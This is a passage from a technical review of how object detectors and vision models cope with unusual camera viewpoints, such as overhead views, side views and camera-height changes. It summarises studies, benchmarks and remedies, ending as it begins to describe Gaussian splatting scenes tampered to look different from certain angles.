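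The researchers set aside one cell in each row and column for testing and trained networks on some or all of the others. The total number of training pictures stayed the same, so a network that trained on more combinations had fewer pictures of each. It still did much better on the combinations left out of training, but somewhat worse on new pictures of the combinations it had trained on.

Filling more cells raises accuracy on the missing combinations even when it brings no training angle closer to the missing one. Madan and colleagues showed this by starting with the nearest angles and adding more and more distant ones. Accuracy also rose when networks trained on cars seen from the front round to the side had to name the same car models seen from the side round to the back.

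Each network in the study learned to estimate both the object's category and its angle, and the main scores combine the two. Separate networks for each task did far better on missing combinations than one network with shared layers, even when the separate networks had an eighth as many neurons. Detectors also share layers between labelling objects and placing boxes, which might similarly make them worse on missing combinations, but the study did not test that.

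To see what changed inside the networks, the researchers scored individual neurons, the units whose activity the network combines into its answer. A useful neuron for recognising a car model is active for that model and not for others (selectivity, *S*), and equally active from every angle (invariance, *I*):

- *S* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the neuron's average activity for its preferred model and *b* its average for the rest
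- *I* = 1 − (highest − lowest activity for the preferred model across angles)
- specialisation = √(*S* × *I*)

Suppose a neuron's activity for one car model is 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 at the five angles, and averages 0.1 for the other models. Its selectivity (*S*), invariance (*I*) and specialisation are all 0.8. Another neuron has an activity of 1.0 for the front view, 0.2 for the other four views and 0.04 for other models. Its selectivity is also 0.8, but its invariance is 0.2, so its specialisation is only 0.4. As networks trained on more combinations, their median specialisation rose along with their accuracy on the combinations left out of training. This fits the idea that specialised neurons help networks recognise models from new angles, but does not prove it.

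These results suggest that a street camera's detector would gain more from a thousand extra photographs of cars taken from many angles than from a thousand extra taken at eye level. They also suggest why overhead views are hard for a detector trained on COCO. COCO contains few overhead pictures of anything, whereas in the grid, every angle missing for one object appeared in training with another.

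### Views that hide the object

A framed painting seen edge-on looks like a thin strip. If it is 100 cm wide and 3 cm thick, its apparent width from a distance is roughly 100 sin θ + 3 cos θ, where θ is the angle away from edge-on. That gives 3 cm at 0°, 12 cm at 5° and 37 cm at 20°. Vision researchers call the edge-on position an accidental viewpoint, because the camera happens to line up with the object so that its shape is hidden.

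*Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) looked for such viewpoints in nine foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks. None of the nine is a detector. Each turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, that other programs can use to label or describe the picture. The models included CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone.

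The researchers scored each view by how much the features change when the camera moves slightly:

instability(*v*) = average of *d*(*f*(*v*), *f*(*u*)) over the views *u* close to *v*.

Here *f*(*v*) is the feature vector for view *v*, and *d* is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them. The study used renders of 8,200 household products, at 5° steps in azimuth, and videos of about 19,000 real objects. A view counted as unstable if its score was in the top 3% for that model and dataset. A side table had no unstable views, and a painting had two, one at each edge.

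A clustering program then divided the unstable views into two groups. The first was mostly accidental views. The second contained views that were merely uncommon, such as an upside-down object or a mattress from an angle that makes it look like a closed laptop. The table shows CLIP's labeling accuracy without further training.

| Type of view | Household products, right label among CLIP's top five | Real objects on video, right label first |
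|---|---|---|
| Stable | 68.7% | 78.6% |
| Uncommon | 42.6% | 68.5% |
| Accidental | 3.0% | 48.4% |

Even edge-on views fail partly because the model lacks training on them. Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained one extra layer on CLIP's features to name the products, then tested it on products left out of training. Its first answer was right for 63.2% of the accidental views, so these views leave more to recognise than the 3.0% suggests. A model can apparently learn that a thin vertical strip is a good clue to wall art, at least in a catalogue with a limited range of products. Accuracy on stable views was still much higher, at 89.6%.

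The nine models agreed far more on accidental views than on uncommon ones. The overlap between two models' lists, calculated like the overlap between boxes, averaged 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for uncommon ones. This fits the two explanations, since an object's geometry is the same for every model but training data differ. However, the division into groups was rough, matching a human annotator's judgement of which views were accidental only 78.3% of the time on average.

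The method is also better at finding the edges of a blind spot than its interior. If a detector misses a car at every elevation above 60°, its features may hardly change between 70° and 75°, so the score would count those views as stable. The method could still provide a warning, because a simple classifier could tell stable from unstable views using the features of a single picture. The classifier was right 82% to 97% of the time on the rendered products, depending on the model, and 72% to 77% on the videos.

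Lost information is a weak explanation for why detectors miss cars seen from above. The roof, bonnet and windscreen are visible, and detectors trained on CODrone did better on images taken from straight overhead than on slanted ones. Lost information is a more plausible explanation for missing a standing person, since only the head and shoulders are visible from directly overhead. It is also more plausible for the most slanted satellite views, on which TernausNet still did poorly after training on them.

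### Where a detector loses an object

A detector can fail at several points between receiving a picture and returning a box. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) traced missed objects through two detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. Both start with regions that might contain an object. For a 640 × 480 pixel picture, Faster R-CNN selects 1,000 of them, while RetinaNet keeps all 163,206. Both then adjust each region's edges, score it for every label and delete duplicate boxes.

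A detector can lose an object at any of these steps. The table illustrates each mechanism with a car below a lamp post and gives the mechanism's share of all missed objects in COCO and in ExDark, a set of internet photographs taken in poor light. An object counted as missed if no box both overlapped it by at least half and scored at least 0.3 for the right label.

| Mechanism | Example | Faster R-CNN, COCO | RetinaNet, COCO | Faster R-CNN, ExDark | RetinaNet, ExDark |
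|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal process | No candidate region covers enough of the car | 20.0% | 5.9% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Regressor | A region covers the car, but the adjustment shifts it onto the pavement | 2.5% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Background classification | A box fits the car, but no label scores 0.3 | 58.2% | 77.9% | 54.0% | 66.9% |
| Interclass classification | A box fits the car, but the label is "cell phone" | 12.2% | 9.5% | 23.0% | 20.4% |
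| Classifier calibration | A box over the front 60% of the car scores 0.5, but one over the front 45% scores 0.8 and displaces it | 7.1% | 6.6% | 13.6% | 12.7% |

In most cases the detector had a box in the right place but failed to label the object. Lowering the threshold can recover some of the objects misclassified as background, but it also produces more false boxes, and it cannot recover a car that no candidate region covers. In Faster R-CNN, the region proposal stage had picked out every object that the detector later dismissed as background. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest that a strong proposal with no detection could serve as a warning of a missed object.

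Wrong labels seem to cause a larger share of misses at unusual viewpoints. Miller and colleagues also tested 2,400 pictures from iCubWorld, in which a person turns a book, bottle or cup at random in front of a robot. Faster R-CNN missed 37.5% of these objects and RetinaNet 48.5%, compared with 28.8% and 32.7% in COCO. Wrong labels accounted for about 56% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 64% of RetinaNet's, roughly five to seven times their share in COCO. They infer that the detectors had too few training pictures from those angles to tell the categories apart.

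*Why Object Detectors Fail*, a follow-up by Miller, Goode and colleagues, complicates that inference. Across the datasets it covers, wrong labels were more common for objects that were large in the picture, while failed proposals were more common for small ones. Objects held up to a robot are presumably large, so their size may explain part of the iCubWorld result. The follow-up also tested the detectors on ObjectNet, whose photographs deliberately vary the viewpoint. Faster R-CNN missed 52.7% of the objects and RetinaNet 45.4%. Wrong labels again made up an unusually large share of the misses, but each photograph features one prominent object, so size may be part of the reason here too.

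The link between size and failed proposals can help diagnose errors from a camera on a tall pole. If raising the camera makes the detector miss people because no proposed region covers them, their size in the image is more likely the cause, and a closer camera or a longer lens may help. If the boxes fit but the labels are wrong, the angle is more likely the cause.

Both detectors are old, and the five mechanisms do not apply directly to newer designs that work without a grid of candidate boxes. Using a larger network to extract features changed little. Faster R-CNN's miss rate fell by at most 2.4 points on COCO and rose slightly on ExDark, and the mix of mechanisms stayed nearly the same.

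### More data and larger classifiers

Much larger differences in scale do matter for classifiers. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 classifiers on renders of 17 objects, including a jeep, a forklift and a park bench. They chose objects that ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time within 10° of upright. They turned each object about one axis at a time in 2° steps, against two suitable photographic backgrounds and a plain grey one.

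Accuracy was 29.5 points lower on average in unusual poses than in upright ones. The smallest drop was 14.5 points, for an EfficientNet-L2 trained on 300 million images with the Noisy Student method, and the largest was 45.5. Classifiers trained on very large datasets generally did best, whether they were convolutional networks or transformers.

Performance depended on more than the amount of training data. A classifier called SWAG trained on 3.6 billion pictures, 12 times as many as EfficientNet-L2, but did not beat it. Abbas and Deny note that EfficientNet-L2's training method, Noisy Student, includes rotated and sheared copies of pictures, while SWAG's does not. Network size also mattered. EfficientNet-B7 trained on the same 300 million pictures as EfficientNet-L2 but has 66 million parameters instead of 480 million, and it did no better than many networks trained on far less data.

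All the classifiers did worst when the object was turned 90° from upright, out of the plane of the picture. A vehicle tipped onto its nose or tail in this way shows its roof or underside to a level camera, so this pose is the closest in the test to an overhead view. Rotating copies of photographs cannot produce this view.

Accuracy fell further when the researchers shrank objects as well as turning them about all three axes, with a combined drop of 24.5 to 78.2 points. For most networks, multiplying the success rate on rotated objects by the success rate on small ones predicted the result well. For example, a classifier that is right 80% of the time on rotated objects and 90% on small ones should be right about 72% of the time on objects that are both. If detectors follow the same rule, a high camera's angle and distance would each reduce accuracy, and their effects would multiply.

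The drop was much smaller on real videos filmed by people walking around objects. Accuracy was 5.2 points lower on average than on ordinary photographs of the same categories, and four networks trained on very large datasets did nearly as well on the videos as on the photographs. People with phones rarely film from directly overhead, though, so these results are better evidence about azimuth than about high elevations.

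### People given more or less time

If people can recognise an object in a picture that a network gets wrong, the picture must contain enough information to identify it. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, using 24 observers and renders of 51 objects on a plain background. Observers chose between two labels for each picture, so guessing would score 50%. Half the observers saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by flickering noise that cut off further processing. Everyone then repeated the task with no time limit and took about two seconds per picture.

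The researchers gave the same choices to five image classifiers and seven vision-language models from 2024 or earlier.

| Viewer or model | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
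| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

The 98.9% accuracy in the untimed test is strong evidence that these pictures still contained the information needed to choose the right label. It doesn't show that people could have named every object unprompted, because they had only two labels to choose from, and the wrong one was often easy to rule out once they had time to look. The extra time may not explain all of the improvement over the 150-millisecond test, because the untimed test showed both labels from the start.

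The table somewhat overstates the gap between the networks and people. Almost half of the unusual poses were in the test because EfficientNet-L2 had mislabelled them, and other networks tend to share its errors. A gap remains on the poses that EfficientNet-L2 had labelled correctly, where the five classifiers averaged 80.0%, against nearly 100% for people without a time limit.

The classifiers also made different mistakes from people who saw the images only briefly. All the classifiers labelled a tilted stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people got it right even after seeing it for 40 milliseconds. The classifiers recognised a jellyfish whose outline could pass for a lampshade, but people had trouble with it at the same viewing time. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the classifiers rely on details and people on overall structure, though the study did not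 vary the two separately. A detector that relies on wheels and headlights would find few of those details in a view from above.

Gemini already matched people on this test in 2024. Nobody outside Google knows exactly what pictures it trained on, so outsiders can't tell whether its success came from more views, more data in general or a different design. The test also used a single centred object and offered two possible answers, whereas a detector has to find the object first.

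### Vision-language models on overhead pictures

*TDBench* tests models on harder questions about overhead pictures of streets, beaches and disaster areas. Its 2025 results cover 16 models, all now superseded, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. The benchmark shows each picture in four orientations, a quarter-turn apart, and gives credit only if the model answers correctly every time. Turning an overhead picture simulates a drone facing another way, so a reliable model should give equivalent answers.

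| Model | Is the object present? One orientation | All four | Where is it? One orientation | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.5% | 81.0% | 69.0% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 80.5% | 64.5% | 15.5% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.0% | 43.0% | 16.5% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.5% | 43.0% | 13.0% | 0.6% |

For the location question, the model had to give a box whose centre fell inside the annotator's box, which is a much looser test than 50% overlap. Most models nearly always failed it in at least one orientation. Some of those failures may come from the way a model writes coordinates, since the same models often correctly reported that the object was there.

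Even on the presence question, GPT-4o's answers depended somewhat on orientation. It was right 80.5% of the time overall, and right in all four orientations 64.5% of the time. The second figure would be 80.5% if orientation made no difference, and 42% if its chance of being right were 80.5% in each orientation independently.

These scores do not measure how much harder an overhead view is, because TDBench has no matching ground-level pictures. They also understate general ability, because TDBench excludes questions that every model in a first trial answered correctly.

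### Adding the missing views to a large model

Large models can also learn from deliberately varied views. In *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) built a training set of 4.6 million captioned images for CLIP and similar models. It includes images of about 24,500 3D models of objects, each rendered from 100 random positions in the upper hemisphere, and frames from videos of real objects. A vision-language model wrote the captions, but it sometimes called a couch a bed when the angle changed, so the researchers told it what each object was.

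The training makes CLIP's features for different views of the same object more similar. It focuses on the views whose features are furthest from the rest, much as VIAT focuses on the worst viewpoints. Unlike VIAT, it needs no 3D reconstruction or search for bad angles. Most of CLIP's original weights stay fixed and only small added modules change, which limits the computation needed and the damage to what the model already does well.

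Training on the new pictures raised CLIP's average accuracy on test sets with unusual viewpoints by 9.6 points for the smallest of three models, 10.2 for the middle one and 8.9 for the largest. Accuracy on other unusual pictures, such as sketches, fell by 2.6, 1.4 and 0.2 points, respectively. The gain supports the missing-data explanation, since CLIP learned something from the new pictures that it had not learned from 400 million captioned ones. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because one test set, ImageNet-V+, uses objects from a collection that also went into the training set. Ruan and colleagues tested labelling, captioning and question answering, but not detection.

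### Tests of newer models

*TDBench* and the comparison with people both predate the vision-language models of 2026. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested newer openly available models (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3) on existing pictures altered in 49 ways. Flipping the pictures vertically lowered the scores of nine of these models by an average of 10.3 points on MMBench, a general test of picture understanding. That was a larger average drop than 39 of the 42 other alterations, including heavy noise and fog, caused at their most severe.

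Orientation therefore still affects models of this generation, but flipping an image is a poor substitute for moving the camera because it reveals no hidden surfaces. Saxena and colleagues also asked the same questions about the flipped images, so a flip could make a sign unreadable or change the correct answer to a question about which object is above another.

None of these studies tests a current detector over the whole viewing hemisphere. Tsourveloudis's 2026 test of open-vocabulary detectors had no matching views from lower elevations, so it cannot show how high the camera must be before OWLv2 would start to miss a car it can detect from ground level.

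## 2023 to 2026: ground-level cameras tested angle by angle, and ways to compensate

Most cameras that film people are mounted on walls, poles or vehicles, only a few metres above the ground. Since 2023, several studies have tested detectors from about these heights, one angle at a time. Others have tried to compensate for angles where detectors perform poorly or for unfamiliar camera positions, mostly without the extra training views used in VIAT and the drone studies.

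### A person filmed at eight angles

In *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (2025), Shams, Nassi and colleagues filmed a person standing at eight angles to the camera, 45° apart. The person stood 2.5, 5 or 10 metres away, and the camera was 0.6, 1.8 or 2.4 metres above the ground. They recorded a minute of video for each of the 72 combinations, and repeated the series in a laboratory, in the morning, in the afternoon and at night. Shams first presented the results in *Securing CCTV Cameras Against Blind Spots* (2024), a talk at the security conference DEF CON.

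They ran five detectors on the videos: Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, SSD (a fast detector from 2016) and two designs from 2022, RTMDet and DiffusionDet. For each video, they averaged the confidence of all boxes labelled "person". The table shows some of the results.

| Detector and light | Camera height | Distance | Front (0°) | Side (90°) | Back (180°) | Other side (270°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
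| YOLOv3, laboratory | 0.6 m | 2.5 m | 0.89 | 0.0 | 0.91 | 0.0 |
| YOLOv3, laboratory | 0.6 m | 5 m | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| YOLOv3, morning | 1.8 m | 5 m | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| SSD, laboratory | 0.6 m | 2.5 m | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| SSD, laboratory | 0.6 m | 5 m | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 | 0.41 |
| Faster R-CNN, afternoon | 1.8 m | 5 m | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, night | 1.8 m | 5 m | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.57 |
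| DiffusionDet, laboratory | 2.4 m | 10 m | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| DiffusionDet, night | 1.8 m | 5 m | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.45 |

Side views were often the hardest. YOLOv3's average score across all heights and distances in the laboratory was 0.91 from the front, 0.86 from the back and 0.44 from the sides. This may be because a person looks narrower from the side, with one arm and leg partly hidden behind the other.

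How well an angle worked depended on the detector and the conditions. In the morning, with the camera 1.8 metres up and 5 metres away, YOLOv3 was more confident from the side than from the front. Faster R-CNN scored at least 0.99 in every position in the afternoon, but only 0.55 from the side at night. In the laboratory, DiffusionDet scored lowest from behind.

Distance had opposite effects on two detectors. In the laboratory, with the camera at a height of 0.6 metres, YOLOv3's side-view scores rose from zero to about 0.9 when the person moved from 2.5 to 5 metres away, while SSD's fell from above 0.9 to about 0.5. A blind spot found with one detector at one distance may therefore not exist for another detector, or for the same detector at a greater distance.

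In this test, the camera's elevation ranged only from about −7° to 31°, measured from the middle of the person's body. The results therefore don't cover a lamp-post camera looking down at 60°.

### Frames with no box

The averages include only the boxes a detector returned. If a detector finds the person in a tenth of the frames, with 0.9 confidence each time, its average is 0.9. If the missed frames counted as zero, the average would be 0.09. A score of 0.0 presumably means the detector found nobody in the whole minute. YOLOv3's lowest laboratory score above zero is 0.26, so the software probably discarded boxes with confidence below about 0.25. The true drop at weak angles could be larger than the drop in the table's averages, and the share of frames with a detection would be a better measure.

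The two side views give a rough idea of how noisy the scores are, because a person's left and right sides look much alike. At night, with the camera 2.4 metres up and 5 metres away, Faster R-CNN scored 0.56 from one side and 1.0 from the other. The light, the background or the person's stance could explain the difference, but body shape probably cannot. A difference of a few tenths between two single positions is therefore weak evidence that angle affects the score. The overall pattern for side views is more reliable because it recurs across many positions.

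The study also appears to have filmed only one person, who stood still in each video. None of the detectors is newer than 2022.

### Construction sites seen from the side

*Robust Computer-Vision based Construction Site Detection for Assistive-Technology Applications* (Feng, Hamilton-Fletcher and colleagues, 2025) tests a wearable system that warns blind and partially sighted pedestrians of construction sites. Volunteers with cameras on their shoulder straps filmed seven sites in New York from six angles and five distances, which gave 210 test frames. At 0°, the volunteer faced one end of the site squarely.

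The system recognised the site in 91% to 94% of frames at angles up to 30°, in 88.6% at 45° and 60°, and in 77.1% at 75°. Each angle had only 35 frames, so the drop from 0° to 75° was from 32 successes to 27. Every failure occurred more than 4 metres from the site. At 75°, the system recognised six of the seven sites from 6 metres, four from 8 metres and three from 10 metres.

The type of object mattered too. The system never missed the sites marked mainly by cones or barrels, which look the same from all sides. It had more trouble with traffic barricades, which are flat and look thin from the side. Temporary walls are also flat, but the system found them from every position, perhaps because of their size and distinctive colour.

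These success rates are for a system that combines three methods. An open-vocabulary detector looks for cones, barriers and walls, a second detector looks for scaffolding poles, and a text reader looks for warning signs. The system reports a site if it finds three construction objects, five poles or one sign, so it can miss several objects and still succeed.

The system also uses very low detection thresholds, as low as 0.005 for a green construction wall. The 210 frames can't be used to measure how many false alarms these thresholds cause, because every frame contained a construction site. On a half-mile test walk, 28% of the frames the system flagged were false alarms, and it missed 23% of the frames that showed a site.

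### Driving cameras at a different height

A carmaker that fits the same detector to an SUV and a small car has to mount the cameras at different heights. Driving systems often use 3D detectors, which estimate where each object is on the ground around the vehicle. The usual scoring counts a box as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the object's true position, with limits from 0.5 to 4 metres, and ignores overlap in the picture.

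Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, simulated the same traffic as seen by six cameras on an SUV and six on a subcompact car. The subcompact's cameras were 50 cm lower and somewhat closer together. Training on one vehicle and testing on the other lowered the average score of six detectors by 19.6 points out of 100. The table shows the results on the subcompact, and its last column covers a remedy described below.

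| Detector | Trained on subcompact images | Trained on SUV images | Trained on SUV images re-rendered from the lower cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |

Lowering a camera by half a metre changes its elevation relative to a car 20 metres away by only about 1.4°, so the car looks almost the same. What changes is how far away it seems to be. On flat ground,

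distance = camera height / tan(angle below the horizon).

Suppose a detector trained with cameras 1.5 metres high is used with one at 1 metre. The point where a car 20 metres away meets the road appears 2.9° below the horizon. From 1.5 metres up, a point at that angle would be 30 metres away. A detector that still relies on the old height therefore places the car 10 metres too far away, and the scoring counts this as a miss even if the detector recognised the car. These drops are thus partly due to position errors, unlike the blind spots of an ordinary detector. StreamPETR's average position error doubled from 0.61 to 1.22 metres, even though this figure covers only boxes close enough to match a real object.

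The formula also predicts that a detector will underestimate distances when the camera is higher than it was in training. *CHARM3R* (2025) found this with the detector GUP Net, which mostly underestimated distances when the camera was 0.76 metres higher. For the detector in the example, lowering the camera by half a metre increases the estimated distance by 50%, while raising it by the same amount reduces the estimate by only 25%. *RECO* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for roadside cameras, where raising and lowering the camera affected detection differently, but turning it left had about the same effect as turning it right.

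*CHARM3R* also reports a far larger drop, for a detector that scored 18.42 for cars on the driving dataset nuScenes but 0.02 on another dataset, CODa. According to *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025), the cameras were 1.51 metres high in nuScenes and 0.75 metres in CODa. The two datasets differ in other ways, so height may explain only part of the drop.

The size of the drop depends on the detector's design. BEVFormer lost about 10 points on the subcompact, while StreamPETR lost 35. BEVFormer divides the ground around the vehicle into a fixed grid and uses the known camera positions to find the pixels that show each cell. Embacher and colleagues suggest that PETR and StreamPETR instead learn position cues tied to the training cameras.

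Their remedy is novel view synthesis. They built a NeRF of each SUV scene, rendered it from the lower camera positions and trained the detectors on the new images. This reduced the average loss on the subcompact from 18.5 points to 7.8, although BEVDet barely improved. The method needs 3D boxes around the moving objects and about an hour and a half of computing per scene, or more than 1,000 hours for the 700 training scenes.

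Correcting the detector's inputs and internal position cues is cheaper than retraining. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, took a StreamPETR model trained on nuScenes and ran it on a real vehicle with five cameras. It scored 4.1 out of 100, although the researchers had given it the correct camera positions. They then made three changes without retraining it:

1. They converted each image to look as if the original type of camera had taken it, which raised the score to 20.0.
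2. They adjusted the detector's internal sense of position for the new camera height, which raised it to 20.7.
3. They matched the detector's memory of earlier frames to the two frames per second it had trained on, since the new cameras recorded ten. This raised it to 42.0.

The height correction added only 0.7 points, compared with 3.2 on another vehicle with one camera. The new cameras were just 20 to 30 cm higher than the originals, but they also had a wider field of view and a faster frame rate. A low score after a change of vehicle may therefore not be caused by viewpoint.

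### A threshold that varies across the picture

The operator of a fixed street camera can lower the detection threshold in the parts of the image where the detector tends to be unsure. To find these parts, Shams and colleagues ran their five detectors on 17 recordings of about four hours each, from cameras overlooking Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo, Broadway in New York and Castro Street in San Francisco. For each pixel, they averaged the confidence of all "person" boxes that covered it.

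All five detectors had areas of low confidence. At Shibuya Crossing, these included the far side of the scene and an area near the camera where a pole partly hid passers-by. The maps therefore combine the effects of angle, size and occlusion. The researchers also showed that pedestrians could use these areas to reduce their chance of being detected.

Their countermeasure divides the confidence *c* of each new box by the average *t* for the pixels it covers:

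adjusted confidence = the smaller of 1 and *c*/*t*.

A box's confidence of 0.3 rises to 0.6 where the average is 0.5, but only to 0.33 where the average is 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the box now counts as a detection only in the first case. The table shows the effect on four of the detectors, averaged over the 17 recordings.

| Detector | People found, before | People found, after | False alarm rate, before | False alarm rate, after |
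|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 93% | 96% | 19% | 22% |
| DiffusionDet | 69% | 96% | 12% | 25% |
| RTMDet | 49% | 93% | 11% | 26% |
| SSD | 18% | 72% | 5% | 19% |

For Faster R-CNN, the share of people found and the false alarm rate both rose by three percentage points. (The paper's text gives the new false alarm rate as 24%, but its figures for the individual recordings average 22%.) The share of people found rose far more for the other detectors, but their false alarm rates at least doubled.

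Since *t* is never above 1, the adjustment cannot lower a score. It effectively lowers the threshold everywhere, most of all in the weak areas. Shams and colleagues did not compare it with lowering the threshold by the same amount across the whole picture, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from varying the threshold by location. SSD and RTMDet may have gained so much mostly because their original thresholds were too high for these scenes.

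Another weakness is that the test labels came from SSD, not from human annotators. The researchers ran SSD on each frame, took one of its "person" boxes as the person to find, and chose a random area without such a box as the empty area. If a box from any other detector touched the empty area, it counted as a false alarm, even if it contained a real person whom SSD had missed. The test also excluded people whom SSD never found from the people to find, although they are the ones such a method most needs to help detect.

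Like any lower threshold, the adjustment cannot recover a person if the detector returns no box for them. Each map also works only for one camera position, one detector and similar lighting, so an operator would need separate maps for day and night.

### Moving the camera to a better view

Ginargiros, Passalis and Tefas (2023), in *Deep Active Perception for Object Detection using Navigation Proposals*, trained a neural network to choose where a simulated drone should move after a low-confidence detection. They first measured an SSD detector's confidence around 3D models of cars and people at many angles and distances. For each low-confidence position, they found the nearest position with high enough confidence, then trained the network to predict the required move from the camera image alone. In one example, the drone had to move 0.40 radians (23°) around the object.

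In use, the network takes over whenever the confidence is below 0.9. The detector still runs while the network is in control, and the system keeps the best result. The researchers ran 100 trials for each method from random starting positions.

| Method | Trials in which confidence rose | Average improvement in those trials |
|---|---|---|
| Staying still | 0% | 0% |
| Random moves | 22% | 60.6% |
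| Network that chooses only a direction | 51% | 66.8% |
| Network that chooses the full move | 67% | 70.4% |

The full network succeeded three times as often as random moves. The system discarded any view that was worse than the first, so random moves could never count as harmful. Any rise in confidence counted as a success, so the 67% may include trials that ended with the detector's confidence still below 0.9. The researchers had also fine-tuned the detector on about 5,000 simulated images from many angles and distances, so it had more training on such views than a detector trained only on street photographs would have.

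The method works best when the drone already has a weak detection to investigate. If it investigated every view without a detection, it would make little progress. *Stochastic Traveling Salesperson Problem with Neighborhoods for Object Detection* (Peng, Wei and Isler, 2024) avoids this problem by assuming that the objects' locations are known. Its program plans a short route that passes through a region around each object from which the detector should recognise it. The program treats each region as a single connected space, which may be too simple, because Hamdi and Ghanem found pockets of failure inside good ranges of angles.

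### Several cameras voting

Multiple fixed cameras could compensate for one another's blind spots. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested a version of this idea on a simulated car with five forward-facing cameras in a row, 30 cm apart. They ran the detector YOLOv8n on each camera's images and combined the detected boxes in three ways: keeping all of them, those that at least half the cameras agreed on, or only unanimous ones. For comparison, they also combined different detectors run on the central camera's images. The table gives average precision out of 100.

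| Setup | Every detection | At least half agree | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One camera, YOLOv8n | 52.2 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Five cameras, YOLOv8n | 38.7 | 37.4 | 30.8 |
| One camera, four detectors | 58.8 | 60.9 | 49.3 |
| One camera, five detectors | 56.3 | 55.9 | 41.0 |

Adding cameras made the results worse under every voting rule, even though the share of cases in which at least one camera was right, averaged over the images, rose from 80.6% to 90.3%. The extra cameras supplied useful information that was lost in the voting.

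One likely reason is that the boxes did not line up. The researchers scored all five cameras against the objects visible from the central one, and an object appears in a slightly different place in each picture. If the cameras point straight ahead, a camera 60 cm to the side sees a car 1.8 metres wide shifted by a third of its width. The overlap between its box and the central camera's box, measured as intersection over union, is then only 50%, the limit for a match. For a pedestrian 50 cm wide, the two boxes do not overlap at all. The outermost cameras scored only 20.6 and 24.3 on their own, which fits this explanation.

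The cameras were also too close together to avoid most blind spots. From 10 metres away, moving 60 cm sideways changes the azimuth by about 3°, whereas the weak side views that Shams and colleagues measured were 90° from the front. Combining different detectors worked better, although the gain was small. RetinaNet, the best single detector, scored 58.8, and the best combination scored only 2.1 points more.

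Feng and colleagues raised the construction-site system's accuracy on the test walk from 86% to 91% by classifying each frame by a majority vote over 50 consecutive frames. The vote was only on whether a site was present, so the boxes did not need to line up across frames.

Cameras on different corners of a junction would be a better test of voting between viewpoints. A person who stands side-on to one camera could be facing another, and in the laboratory YOLOv3 scored 0.0 for the side-on view and 0.89 for the facing view. The system would have to match people by their position on the ground, since the same person would appear in very different places in the two images. It would also need a rule that lets a confident detection from one camera override the lack of a detection from another.

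## 2025: objects made to look different from different angles

Unlike a real car, a car in a digital 3D scene can have one surface when viewed from street level and another when viewed from overhead. Researchers showed in 2025 that someone can tamper with such a scene so that an object looks normal from most positions and wrong from a few. To judge how well this works, we need to know how often the detector would have missed the unaltered object from the same angles. The same is true of studies of patterned cars and clothes.

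### Coloured blobs that change with the angle

The tampered scenes use 3D Gaussian splatting, a 2023 method for novel view synthesis. Like a NeRF, it starts from ordinary photographs, but it stores the scene as many small, soft-edged blobs instead of a neural network. Each blob has a position, size, shape, opacity and colour. To make a picture, the program projects the blobs onto the image and blends them from front to back, which is fast enough for live video.

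One fixed colour per blob would not look realistic, because the highlight on a car's bonnet moves as the viewer moves, an effect that *When 3D Gaussian Splatting Recovers Real Surfaces* (2026) describes. Each blob therefore has a base colour and a set of numbers that adjust it for the direction of view:

colour = base colour + sum over patterns of (stored number × value of the pattern in that direction).

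The simplest patterns change gradually from one side to the other. For example, if a blob's green value is 0.4 + 0.3 sin *e*, where *e* is the camera's elevation, the value is 0.4 from the side, 0.55 from 30° and 0.7 from directly overhead. Finer patterns allow sharper changes. According to *Compact 3D Gaussian Splatting for Static and Dynamic Radiance Fields* (2024), 48 of the 59 numbers stored for each blob describe its colour. Of those, 45 describe how the colour changes with direction, according to *Compact Neural Appearance Models for Efficient Gaussian Splatting* (2026).

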